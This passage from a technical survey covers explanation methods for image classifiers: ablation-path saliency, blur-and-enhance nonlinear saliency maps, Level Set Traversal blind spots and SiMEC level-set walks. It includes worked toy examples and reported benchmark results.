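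These results apply to boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on two-class problems with at most 57 inputs. Chagas and colleagues say the approach could extend to other models that output a confidence, but they did not test it on image networks. The guarantee might also be too strict for photographs, because the fixed region would probably have to cover most of the picture. If the explanation fixed only the goldfinch's breast, the other pixels could take any values, including those of a canary or an adversarial pattern.

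## Ordering pixels by deletion paths on both sides of the boundary

Sagemüller and Verdier (2023), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, optimise a sequence of masks that runs from the intact photograph to the baseline. The explanation is the order in which the pixels disappear, which gives a ranking that sufficient and destroying regions lack.

### Ablation paths and their scores

Let $\phi_t(u)$ be the share of pixel $u$ that the baseline $\tilde{x}$ has replaced at time $t$. A value of 0 leaves the pixel intact and a value of 1 deletes it, which reverses the mask values of Fong and Vedaldi. The image at time $t$ is

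$$x_t = (1-\phi_t)\odot x + \phi_t \odot \tilde{x}$$

An ablation path is a sequence of such masks, for $t$ from 0 to 1, that meets three conditions:

- It starts with nothing deleted and ends with everything deleted, so $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 = 1$ at every pixel.
- $\phi_t(u)$ never decreases, so deleted content does not come back.
- The deleted area grows at constant speed, so the average of $\phi_t$ over all pixels equals $t$.

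Because the path deletes pixels at a constant speed, $t$ is the fraction of the image deleted so far. Without this constraint, a path could score well by keeping the image nearly intact for most of the time and deleting almost all of it at the end.

The retaining score is the average class confidence along the path:

$$R(\phi) = \int_0^1 p_c(x_t)\,dt$$

The score $R(\phi)$ is high if the prediction holds while much of the image is deleted along the path $\phi$. The dissipating score, $1 - R(\phi)$, is high if the prediction fails early. A contrastive score combines the two as $R(\phi^+) - R(\phi^-)$, where $\phi^+$ is a path that should keep the class and $\phi^-$ is one that should lose it.

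Any heatmap defines ablation paths that delete the pixels in order of attribution. The average confidence along a path is the insertion score if the least important pixels are deleted first, and the deletion score if the most important are deleted first, provided that both scores use the same baseline. A path also defines a heatmap, given by the average amount of each pixel that remains along the path, $1 - \int_0^1 \phi_t(u)\,dt$.

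### Integrated Gradients as the first step of the search

The search can start from the straight path, $\phi_t(u) = t$ for every pixel, which fades the whole image evenly into the baseline. Increasing $\phi_t(u)$ slightly changes the confidence at the rate

$$g_t(u) = -(x_u - \tilde{x}_u)\,\frac{\partial p_c(x_t)}{\partial x_u}$$

The straight path visits the same images as Integrated Gradients, so averaging this rate over the path gives

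$$\int_0^1 g_t(u)\,dt = -(x_u - \tilde{x}_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_c(x_t)}{\partial x_u}\,dt = -\text{IG}_u(x)$$

If the search can only delay or hasten each pixel's deletion by its own fixed amount at every $t$, delaying each pixel in proportion to its Integrated Gradients attribution increases the retaining score fastest. Integrated Gradients is therefore equivalent to stopping a mask optimisation after its first step.

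The match is not quite exact, because a shift that is the same at every $t$ would also move the two end points, which must stay fixed. A valid shift has to shrink to zero at both ends, so it gives gradients from the middle of the path more weight than Integrated Gradients does.

The full search carries on from there, and each round has four parts:

1. Calculate $g_t$ at a number of masks along the path.
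2. Add a small multiple of $g_t$ to each mask to raise the retaining score, or subtract it to raise the dissipating score.
3. Smooth each mask, so that neighbouring pixels disappear at similar times.
4. Project the result back to a valid path. This means undoing any decrease over time, clipping the values to between 0 and 1, and adjusting the timing until the mask at time $t$ again covers a share $t$ of the image.

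In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, the straight path leaves the class at $t = 0.5$, when $x_1$ has faded to 0.5. If the search follows the score instead of the confidence, $g_t$ is $(-1, 0)$ everywhere on that path. A step of 0.1 towards retaining lowers the first mask value to $t - 0.1$, and the new timing changes the two mask values to $(t - 0.05,\ t + 0.05)$, except near the ends. The path now leaves the class at $t = 0.55$. The same step in the other direction moves the exit only to 0.494, because it darkens $x_1$ so much that $x_2$ becomes the brighter pixel. The next round's gradients act mostly on $x_2$.

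### A classifier that only answers yes or no

Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for the class and 0 for anything else. If a path leaves the class once and never returns, its retaining score is the time $t$ at which it crosses the decision boundary. Because the deleted area grows at constant speed, $t$ is also the share of the image deleted at the crossing. The best retaining path therefore crosses at the largest deletion mask on the boundary, and the best dissipating path crosses at the smallest one.

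Fong and Vedaldi call the corresponding searches for a single mask the preservation game and the deletion game. A path passes through every area from 0 to 1, so it needs no weight to balance area against confidence.

The equivalence holds only if some path to the largest mask stays inside the class, which is guaranteed only when deleting more pixels never restores a lost label. Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph shows that real classifiers can violate this second condition. If a path re-enters the class, its retaining score is the total time it spends there.

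The two-pixel classifier does meet the condition. Let it answer "yes" as long as the brighter pixel is above 0.5.

| Path | Image at the boundary | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Fade both pixels evenly | (0.5, 0.45) | 0.50 |
| Delete $x_1$, then $x_2$ | (0, 0.5) | 0.72 |
| Best retaining path: delete $x_2$, then $x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| Fastest dissipating path: darken both to 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.47 |

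The best retaining path deletes all of $x_2$, which is half the image, and then half of $x_1$, which is another quarter. It keeps $x_1$ longest, and the resulting heatmap is $(0.75, 0.25)$. The fastest dissipating path deletes 50% of $x_1$ and 44% of $x_2$, an average of 47%, and crosses the boundary at the nearest point.

A yes-or-no answer determines only where the dissipating path crosses the decision boundary. The path can darken the pixels in any order on the way to $(0.5, 0.5)$ and finish in any order afterwards, with the same score. The answer's gradient is also zero everywhere except at the boundary, so in practice the search needs the classifier's confidence.

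### Why the two paths disagree

Reversing the order of the best retaining path may not give a good dissipating path. In the two-pixel example, the reversed order deletes $x_1$ first, and the image stays in the class until $t = 0.72$. Simply fading both pixels at the same rate takes it out of the class sooner. One bright pixel is enough to keep the image in the class, just as one seal is enough in the photograph of several seals, so both pixels must be darkened to remove it.

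The imbalance can also go the other way. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion masks were sparser than preservation masks, and explains that destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. That fits a classifier that needs several parts of an object together, like the two-pixel classifier with a minimum instead of a maximum.

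Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, built paths greedily, changing a fixed number of pixels at each step and choosing those whose gradients indicated the largest effect. Working only in the deletion direction gave their best deletion score, and working only in the insertion direction gave their best insertion score. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found that on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion scores of the methods they compared but the worst insertion scores (0.065 and 0.154 respectively with ResNet-50).

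Some of the disagreement comes from the fill. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* compared four variants of Integrated Gradients and found that, when a fixed colour replaced the pixels, their ranking changed with the order of removal. One variant ranked best when the least relevant pixels were removed first and worst when the most relevant were removed first. A better fill cannot remove all of the disagreement, because it also occurs in the two-pixel example, where the black fill is harmless.

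A path also uses the same deletion order no matter how much area is kept. Suppose patch $c$ alone gives a confidence of 0.6, while patches $a$ and $b$ give 0.9 together but 0 separately. The best single patch to keep is $c$, and the best pair is $a$ and $b$. No ablation path can include both choices, because it would have to bring $c$ back after deleting it.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove that if the best subset of pixels at each size contains the next smaller one, the order with the best insertion score gives all of these subsets. They consider this condition unrealistic for many models, and note that any explanation that uses a single heatmap relies on it. They also treat insertion and deletion as equivalent when both use the same fill. This equivalence does not extend to the usual deletion score, which removes the most important pixels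 first. Their deletion curve removes the least important pixels first, so both of their curves measure the effect of keeping the most important ones.

### Straddling the boundary

Sagemüller and Verdier deal with the disagreement by optimising a retaining path and a dissipating path together, with a penalty on the distance between them. With a squared distance, the pair maximises

$$R(\phi^+) - R(\phi^-) - \lambda \int_0^1 \lVert \phi^+_t - \phi^-_t \rVert^2\,dt$$

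The retaining path $\phi^+$ is chosen to stay in the class as long as possible and $\phi^-$ to leave it as early as possible, but the two masks at any time $t$ have to be similar. To meet all three requirements, the paths run along the decision boundary, one on each side.

A short calculation shows what draws them there. Take two nearby masks and write $d_t = \phi^+_t - \phi^-_t$. Both cover the same area, so the entries of $d_t$ add up to zero. To first order, the difference in confidence is $h_t \cdot d_t$, where $h_t$ is the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, minus its average over the pixels. Subtracting the penalty leaves $h_t \cdot d_t - \lambda \lVert d_t \rVert^2$, which is largest at

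$$d_t = \frac{h_t}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{with the value } \frac{\lVert h_t \rVert^2}{4\lambda}$$

The pair therefore gains most where the confidence changes most steeply with the mask. With two classes, softmax multiplies the gradient by $p(1-p)$, which is largest on the boundary. The difference between the two masks there, apart from the subtracted average, is the boundary normal multiplied pixel by pixel by the difference between image and baseline. This product marks the pixels that would change the decision at that stage of the deletion. The calculation ignores the requirement that masks never shrink, which can keep the paths from reaching the steepest places.

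In the two-pixel example, both paths can darken the image to about $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $t = 0.47$. Until $t = 0.75$, $x_2$ then fades to black while one path holds $x_1$ just above 0.5 and the other holds it just below. The classifier therefore gives opposite answers to two almost identical images for more than a quarter of the way, and both paths still achieve their best possible scores. The paths that looked incompatible were only two of many optimal solutions, and the penalty selects a pair that agrees.

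If both pixels fade steadily up to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the heatmap of the pair is about $(0.56, 0.44)$, so $x_2$ gets far more weight than the 0.25 it had on the retaining path alone. Other paths to the same point give $x_1$ a weight from 0.50 to 0.61. In this example, the method determines only the part of the order that decides the label.

### Keeping the masks from drawing patterns

The penalty favors pairs of images that differ very little but get different labels, like an adversarial example and its original. Only the smoothing step guards against adversarial patterns, and the user chooses how strongly to smooth.

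Zhang and McMillan run a retaining search without such a restraint. Their method optimises five masks, which keep from 10% to 90% of the image, and fills the rest with a new random colour at each step. It starts with the smallest mask, and each larger one has to contain the one before. The resulting sequence is close to an ablation path with five points. The heatmap is the average of the five masks.

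They ran three checks besides the insertion score. The first is the ordinary deletion score. The second removes the late-layer feature detectors that supported the prediction on the original photograph and measures what share of the insertion score remains. The third starts the search from a black picture instead of the photograph and tests whether it can produce a requested class. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step that would move the network's internal activations further from their values on the original photograph. The relaxed version only stops inactive units from switching on.

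| Masks | Insertion | Deletion | Score that survives | Black picture gets the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| ClipGrad, strict | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| ClipGrad, relaxed | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |
| Fixed-area mask | 0.516 | 0.149 | 41% | not tested |

The unrestrained masks had by far the best insertion score and the worst deletion score of any method in the comparison. The most damaging result is from the black pictures, which contain no evidence for any class, so the shapes of the masks must have supplied it. The test with the feature detectors supports the same conclusion but is less reliable across architectures. On a vision transformer, a similar test gave the unrestrained masks 0.453, within the range of established methods, although the model still assigned 99.5% of black pictures to the requested class.

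Zhang and McMillan did not include ablation paths in their comparison, so it is unknown whether smoothing alone would pass the test with black pictures. Smoothing restricts the shape of a mask, but a smooth blob could in principle still resemble an object. ClipGrad instead restricts the mask's effect inside the network.

### Benchmarks and cost

Sagemüller and Verdier report that their paths can compete with earlier methods on existing benchmarks but require more computation. In return, the paths provide more detailed information and a better chance of checking an explanation. A user can look at the partly deleted images on both sides of the boundary and see where the confidence falls, which a finished heatmap does not allow. Sagemüller and Verdier also warn that saliency methods may disagree, and that it is hard to quantify how faithful any one explanation is.

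Deletion paths take a lot of computation because they require a gradient for every mask in every round. With 20 masks and 200 rounds, one path takes 4,000 gradients and a pair straddling the boundary takes 8,000, compared with 20 to 300 for Integrated Gradients.

In *Saliency as a Schedule*, Singh and Namboodiri use those numbers of masks and rounds for a simpler kind of path. They optimise a single map $m$ and derive all the masks from it. The kept share of pixel $u$ in mask $k$ is $\sigma(m_u - \tau_k)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1 and the program sets each threshold $\tau_k$ so that the kept area grows in equal steps. These masks are nested by construction and need no projection. However, a pixel that outlasts another at one stage outlasts it at every stage. This rules out the straddling pair in the two-pixel example, where $x_1$ has to fade further than $x_2$ at first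 and less later.

Their objective adds the insertion and deletion aims, with no penalty on area. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the method scored 0.677 on insertion and 0.151 on deletion. Integrated Gradients scored 0.543 and 0.273, and the plain gradient 0.504 and 0.247. Over three datasets and two networks, the method came first on 15 of 18 measures, and the other three were all for handwritten digits. These results are some evidence for the method because they optimised with blur and tested with the interpolated, noisy fill from ROAD. But the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and for ImageNet they show examples without scores.

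Møller and colleagues train a second network to predict the order from the classifier's internal features, which avoids a search for each image. Because the retaining score is an average over $t$, they need only pick a few random numbers $k$ for each training image, keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and reward the confidence that remains. They add random noise to the ranking so that they can estimate gradients, and they vary the fill between black, blur and noise so that the network cannot adapt to any one of them.

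On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, the difference between insertion and deletion scores averaged 0.494 for this method, 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. The method ranked first for three classifiers and fifth for VGG16. With different test fills on one classifier, its score ranged from 0.261 with blur to 0.466 with black, but it beat RISE and Integrated Gradients each time. Once trained, it was about 3,000 times faster than RISE. A drawback of this speed is that the network's prediction is never checked against the image being explained, and Møller and colleagues found that it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

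## Blurring an image while raising the confidence of a chosen class

*When saliency goes off on a tangent* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) describes a method that both removes content from a photograph and adds to it, whereas ablation paths only remove content. The method blurs the pixels that have little influence on a chosen class and amplifies the others until the network's confidence in that class is almost 100%. The pixels left unblurred form a saliency map, called nonlinear to distinguish it from the gradient saliency map, which uses only the slope at the original photograph.

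### The loop

For a chosen class $c$, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient $g_n$ of the network's output for $c$ at the current image $x_n$.
2. Measure the gradient's length at each pixel over the three colour channels, and blur the pixels where it is below a threshold $L$.
3. Push the other pixels a small distance along the gradient, and clip all values to the valid range.
4. Recompute the gradient at the new image and repeat.
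5. Look back over the whole trajectory, keep the image with the highest confidence in $c$, and cover its blurred pixels in white to get the map.

With $B_L$ for the selective blur and $h$ for the step size, one round is

$$x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(B_L(x_n) + h\,g_n\big)$$

This formula adds the gradient step to every pixel, although the paper's text describes adding it only to the highlighted ones. The map could therefore leave out pixels that contribute much of the rise in confidence. For example, if 5% of the pixels stay sharp and have gradients five times as large as the rest, the other 95% would still account, to first order, for 43% of the rise that the gradient step produces.

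Rosenzweig and colleagues blur the unimportant pixels because covering more than about 20% of a picture in a plain colour tends to make the classifier label it a puzzle, as Agarwal and Nguyen also found with grey. Blurring alone would not work because it eventually makes the picture too vague to classify. They also say that the gradient step alone pushes the pixels to the limits of their brightness range and stops there, without raising the classifier's confidence in the class by much.

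Blurring is not always needed to raise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient of a class's confidence, without blurring, until the confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable. When they added blurring and set the weakest pixels to zero, the pictures became easier to recognise but the confidence was usually lower. So blurring may be needed less for reaching high confidence than for reaching it through features a person can see.

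The loop does not generally converge, because blurring destroys detail that later steps cannot restore. If it blurs a pixel that the class depends on, the confidence can fall and not recover. A gradient step can add new detail to the blurred area, but that detail comes from the network, not the photograph. The method therefore has to go back and pick the best image on the trajectory. Rosenzweig and colleagues consider this sufficient, since small enough steps should pass close to the maximum even if the trajectory then moves away from it.

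### How much had to be blurred first

Rosenzweig and colleagues ran the method on five standard networks and showed results for eight photographs with one of these networks, Xception. For each photograph, they raised the confidence of the two classes that the network ranked highest. Some classes rose from 0.01% confidence to above 95%.

Confidence in some classes rose almost immediately, but in others it rose only after the loop had blurred most of the picture. The table lists the four classes for which the paper states the point at which confidence rose. The score gap is the top class's score minus the listed class's score, calculated from their two confidences.

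| Class raised | Original label | Original confidence | Score gap | Share blurred before the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | Tench | 0.27% | 5.9 | 5–10% |
| Whistle | Hummingbird | 0.06% | 7.4 | 5–10% |
| Border collie | English springer | 0.01% | about 9 | 50–75% |
| Sombrero | Cowboy hat | 0.01% | about 9 | 75–95% |

Rosenzweig and colleagues explain the threshold by competition between classes. The blur has to destroy the evidence for rival classes before the chosen class can win, so the threshold corresponds to the share of the picture that supports those rivals. They also treat a high threshold as a sign that the network is strongly nonlinear near the image, which would make the plain gradient misleading there. These two readings differ, because evidence for a rival class can cover most of a picture even if the classifier is linear.

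Of the four classes in the paper's examples, the two with the lowest original confidence have the two highest thresholds, which counts against the paper's claim that the threshold is not directly related to the original confidence. A linear classifier could produce the same pattern, because closing a score gap of 9 takes about one and a half times as many equal steps as closing a gap of 5.9, and the loop would have blurred more of the image by then. Four classes are too few to confirm this explanation or rule it out.

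The whistle photograph does not fit the suggested link between blur thresholds and nonlinearity. Its threshold was only 5–10%, so the gradient at the original image should have been a good guide. Yet it is one of the two cases Rosenzweig and colleagues use to show that linear and nonlinear maps disagree. Blur thresholds may still reflect the shape of the network's function, but checking that would require comparing them with measured curvature.

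### Two dogs and a hummingbird

The other case is a photograph of a fair with one dog at the front left and another at the back right. The network labelled it "English springer" with 99.98% confidence and gave "Border collie" 0.01%. The plain gradient highlighted both dogs about equally for both classes. With 95% of the picture masked, the nonlinear map for "English springer" showed the front dog and the map for "Border collie" showed the back one.

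The map shows only that the loop could turn the back dog into a Border collie more easily than the front one. Rosenzweig and colleagues go further and conclude that the network identified the back dog as a Border collie, probably wrongly, since it looks to them like another springer. But the loop exaggerates small differences between the dogs. If the back dog has a slightly larger gradient for "Border collie", it stays sharp while the front dog gets blurred, which widens the difference in the next round. Running the network on a separate crop of each dog would be a more direct test of how it classifies them.

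The plain gradient may not have been wrong to highlight both dogs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a test image made of several photographs in a grid, including two of dogs from different classes. The network classified each dog correctly when shown alone, but in the grid, the features of one dog influenced the class score of the other. A map that highlights both dogs can therefore be faithful to the network, even though a person would expect it to highlight only one dog for each class.

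In the second photograph, a hummingbird sits on a feeder. Both kinds of map highlighted the bird for "hummingbird". For "whistle", the plain gradient highlighted the bird and the feeder, while the nonlinear map highlighted only the feeder. The nonlinear map looks more sensible here, and Rosenzweig and colleagues say the same of their examples in general, though a map can look sensible and still misrepresent the network.

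They also compared their maps with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion sensitivity, which covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM did about as well on the hummingbird, because it also separated the bird from the feeder, and it does not need to compute gradients repeatedly. Its ability to tell classes apart has also been tested more broadly. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports 70.58% in a version of the pointing game that used the network's top five classes for each picture and allowed a class to be rejected based on its map. There is no comparable figure for the nonlinear maps.

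In the most useful check in their paper, Rosenzweig and colleagues blurred the pixels of the original photographs that the nonlinear map had selected. Confidence in the corresponding class fell, with two exceptions. Unlike the enhanced images, this tests how the network responds to content that was already there. An exception may not mean that the map was wrong, since another part of the picture may be enough for the class, as with the several seals. A fall is strong evidence for the map only if it is larger than the fall from blurring an equal number of other pixels. If a class starts at 0.01%, its confidence can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

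The evidence for this method is eight photographs, with no aggregate score. Relying on examples alone was common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) found that 33% of the papers it reviewed evaluated their explanations only with anecdotal evidence. The photographs show that repeated blurring and enhancement can produce maps that differ from a single gradient's, but not how often the new maps are better. Rosenzweig and colleagues say the importance of their maps for interpretability is unclear at this stage, and they leave the test to applications such as medical images.

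### Adding evidence and finding it

Even a perfect search for the pixels that can strengthen a class may not find the pixels that produced the original prediction. In a variant of the three-pixel example, let the score be $3a + b - 0.5$ and the image $(0, 1, 1)$. The score is 0.5, so the image is in the class. It is there because of $b$, since blackening $b$ lowers the score to −0.5, while $a$ is already black and contributes nothing to the score.

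The gradient is $(3, 1, 0)$. With a blur threshold between 1 and 3, the loop blurs $b$ and $c$ and brightens $a$ until $a$ is white. The score is then at least 2.5 and the confidence at least 0.92, up from 0.62. The nonlinear map highlights $a$, the only pixel too dark to contribute to the score. Blurring $a$ in the original image would reveal the mistake, because light mixed in from the neighbouring pixels would raise the confidence instead of lowering it.

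Similar loops can create images of a class from almost nothing. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) generates pictures of a class such as "gorilla" by combining gradient steps with blurring and the removal of pixels that contribute little. Nguyen and colleagues started from a picture with no object in it, so the location of whatever appears cannot be used to find evidence in that picture.

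Starting from a photograph makes the distinction harder to see. The method in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) changes a photograph to raise a class score, while a penalty keeps the network's internal activations close to their original values:

$$\max_x \; f_c(x) - \lambda\,\lVert a(x) - a(x_0) \rVert$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at an early or middle layer, and both images undergo the same random crops and noise at each step. Raising the confidence of "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana changed the picture a great deal, although this was one of the classes whose scores the iguana lowered most. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the animal. A viewer could also overlook a class that a photograph already shows perfectly, because the picture would not need to change.

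Their remedy is to calculate a separate attribution map on the original photograph and use it to decide where the changes are visible. They scale this map against a large set of natural images, so a picture with no evidence for a school bus can show no changes at all. Rosenzweig and colleagues' loop has no such step. Their examples are less extreme than the school bus, since "Border collie" and "whistle" were the runners-up among a thousand classes and the photographs probably contained some evidence for them. But that evidence may not be in the places where the loop could most easily add more.

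In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) provide a test in which the cause of the prediction is known. They placed a patch of optimised noise, covering about 2% of the picture, away from the main object. With noise values outside the normal brightness range, they raised the confidence of a chosen class to at least 90% in 79% of attempts. The picture had a different label without the patch, so the patch caused the new one.

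They then followed the gradient over the whole picture until the original label came back, and added up the size of the changes at each pixel. For a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", many of the changes were outside the patch and accentuated the whale's body. When they only pushed the picture away from "baseball", at least half of the change was still outside the patch. For two other pictures, labelled "iPod" and "tree frog", the changes were mostly outside the patch. So the places where an image can most easily gain or lose a class can be quite different from the place that caused the prediction. This evidence also comes from only a few pictures, and the loop did not include any blurring, but it is stronger than the evidence from the two dogs because the right answer is known.

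The network may not process an enhanced picture in the same way as a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared photographs of a class with images optimised to excite that class. In the first two thirds of the layers of Inception-V1, a standard photo classifier, the two kinds of image produced activations about as different as those of photographs from unrelated classes. Rosenzweig and colleagues report no such check for their enhanced pictures, which reach more than 95% confidence, possibly through different processing from the original picture.

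The pictures in *Feature Accentuation* passed a similar check. The activations they produced in the network correlated with those of real photographs of the class even more strongly than the photographs' activations correlated with one another. This makes it more plausible that the network normally uses the added features, but it doesn't locate them in the original photograph. In another test, participants saw an explanation of why a photograph excited an internal feature of the network, then chose which of two similar photographs would also excite it. They were right 58.4% of the time with the enhanced picture, 55.9% with the photographs that excited the feature most, and 50.3% with no explanation.

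## Changing an image while its class confidence stays the same

Attacks, deletion and blurring explain a prediction by changing the class confidence. Another approach is to keep the confidence constant and see how much of the image can change. If the thistle in the goldfinch photograph turns into a fence post and the confidence stays at 0.99, the thistle probably did not matter. But the main object can also change without lowering the confidence. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) changed a photograph of a goose until it looked like a dog, while the network's confidence in the goose class stayed high.

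### Level Set Traversal

Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, walks from a source image towards a target image $x_t$ of another class. It uses the gradient $g$ of $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the source's class. This function has the same level sets as the confidence $p_c$, so $g$ is perpendicular to them. With $\Delta = x_t - x$ for the difference between the target and the current image, one step is

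$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g\right) + u$$

The term in brackets is the direction towards the target without its component along the gradient. Moving along it keeps the confidence constant to first order, but a level set can curve away from a straight step. The small push $u$ corrects for this by moving against $g$, which raises the confidence, and it changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The walk stops if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below the source's. There is no upper limit on the confidence, so the walk stays in a region of high confidence rather than on one exact level set.

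On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used $\eta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and 400 steps, which took about a second per image when they processed 100 images together.

Removing the component along the gradient hardly slows the walk, because it rules out only one of 150,528 dimensions at each step. In a test on 500 images, the root-mean-square difference from the target, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.141 after 100 steps, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. The difference shrank by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 steps, the same rate as if the walk had moved straight toward the target and covered 1% of the remaining distance at each step.

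The push matters much more. Without it, the average difference at the end was 0.093, but a push a tenth of the usual size reduced this to 0.007. The push is in effect a small adversarial attack in favour of the source class, so the final image is the target photograph plus a faint pattern that raises the network's confidence in "goose".

The main test used about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each. The networks were a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, each in a standard and a robust version. A structural similarity of 1 means two pictures are identical. The last three columns give the average confidence in the source's class.

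| Network | Difference from target | Structural similarity | Source image | Straight lines | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.973 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.898 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues call the final images blind spots. For the standard ResNet-50, they differ from the target images by about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph. Only the robust transformer's blind spots contain clearly visible traces of the source image.

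### Straight lines and triangles

A photograph of a dog with a faint pattern that makes a network answer "goose" is an adversarial example, and there was nothing new about those in 2023. The new finding was how these images connect to the source. On the straight line from a source image to its blind spot, the standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.96 in the source's class. An ordinary targeted attack gave a very different result. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence was high at both ends of the line between a real image of the class and an adversarial one, but fell to nearly zero in between. (The Boundary Attack's walk between photographs preserves the label but not the confidence.)

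Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like because such lines run from one goose image to blind spots near many different targets. They tested only lines to images that their own algorithm had found, so the evidence supports only the claim that part of the region is star-shaped.

The region is not convex, because a straight line between two of its images can leave it. Convexity was tested on ten triangles per source image, each with the source at one corner and blind spots at the other two. The network was run on 66 evenly spaced mixtures of the corner images in each triangle. For the standard ResNet-50, 51% of the mixtures had a confidence no more than 0.1 below the source's. Allowing a drop of 0.3 raised the share only to 54%, so the confidence mostly either stayed close to the source's or fell sharply. It also fell sharply soon after a line from the source passed the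 blind spot.

Adversarial training widened the ResNet-50's high-confidence region, with 79% of the mixtures within 0.1 of the source's confidence. This could be partly because the robust network's blind spots were farther from their targets, since shorter walks also give higher average confidence. But after 200 steps, the standard network's images were even farther from the targets and its average was only 0.70, compared with the robust network's final 0.83, so the widening looks real.

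The transformer doesn't show the same effect clearly. With an allowed confidence drop of 0.1, its share fell from 67% to 43% after adversarial training, and the robust version had a slightly higher share only when the allowed drop was 0.3. On CIFAR-10, three robust networks had shares above 99%, compared with 81% for a standard one, but their walks ended more than five times as far from the targets.

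A plausible reason for the widening is that robust training teaches a network to give the same answer to every image within a fixed distance, including images that a person would label differently. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a digit classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 87% within such a distance. Digits altered within that distance reduced the classifier's agreement with people to 60%.

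### SiMEC and the directions that leave the output unchanged

Level Set Traversal needs a target image. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, instead calculate all the directions in which a small change has no effect on the output. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. A small change $v$ in the input moves the output by $Jv$, and the squared length of that movement is

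$$\lVert Jv \rVert^2 = v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top J$$

The matrix $G$ measures a change in the image by how far it moves the output. Mathematicians call this pulling the output's metric back to the input. By this measure, two different images can be at distance zero. In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022), Benfenati and Marta prove that two images joined by a path of length zero always get the same output.

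The directions of length zero are the eigenvectors of $G$ with eigenvalue 0. The SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) algorithm calculates these eigenvectors, takes a small step along one of them, and recalculates $G$ at the new point. A companion algorithm, SiMExp, follows the other eigenvectors to change the output.

In the three-pixel example with the score $3a + b - 2$, $J$ is the gradient $(3, 1, 0)$, so

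$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The directions $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, -3, 0)$ both have length zero. The first changes only pixel $c$, and the second brightens $a$ while darkening $b$ three times as much.

SiMEC keeps the confidence of every class constant, while Level Set Traversal does so for only one class. Even with every confidence fixed, an image can change in many ways. A classifier for handwritten digits has 784 inputs and ten confidences that add up to 1, so at most nine independent directions change the output and at least 775 do not.

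The first tests were small enough to plot. A network learned a function of two inputs whose level sets are circles, and SiMEC traced one of these circles in 1.5 million tiny steps. With much larger steps, the curve soon drifted off the circle. On a poorly trained network, the curve was egg-shaped because SiMEC follows the function the network has learned, even if that function is wrong. Benfenati and Marta also traced the decision boundary of a classifier with two inputs, and the pressures and volumes at which a network predicted the same gas temperature.

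The original theory required smooth networks. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) extended it to convolutional and ReLU networks. One version of the algorithm stops when $G$ jumps, a sign that the walk has entered another linear region. Over 1,000 steps, the network's confidence stayed at 99.78% for an image of a 0 and 99.64% for an image of a 5. Over the same number of SiMExp steps from an image of a 4, confidence in 4 fell from 99.7% to 29.7%, while confidence in 9 rose to 70.5%.

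Calculating the eigenvectors of $G$ would be much harder for photographs. For an image with 150,528 values, $G$ has more than 22 billion entries, and the calculation time grows with the cube of the number of values.

### Later uses in explanation

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) adapts SiMEC to explain transformers. A transformer first converts each image patch or piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and SiMEC changes these embeddings step by step. The user can choose which patches may change and freeze the rest. The network still labelled an image of an 8 as "8" after 1,000 steps.

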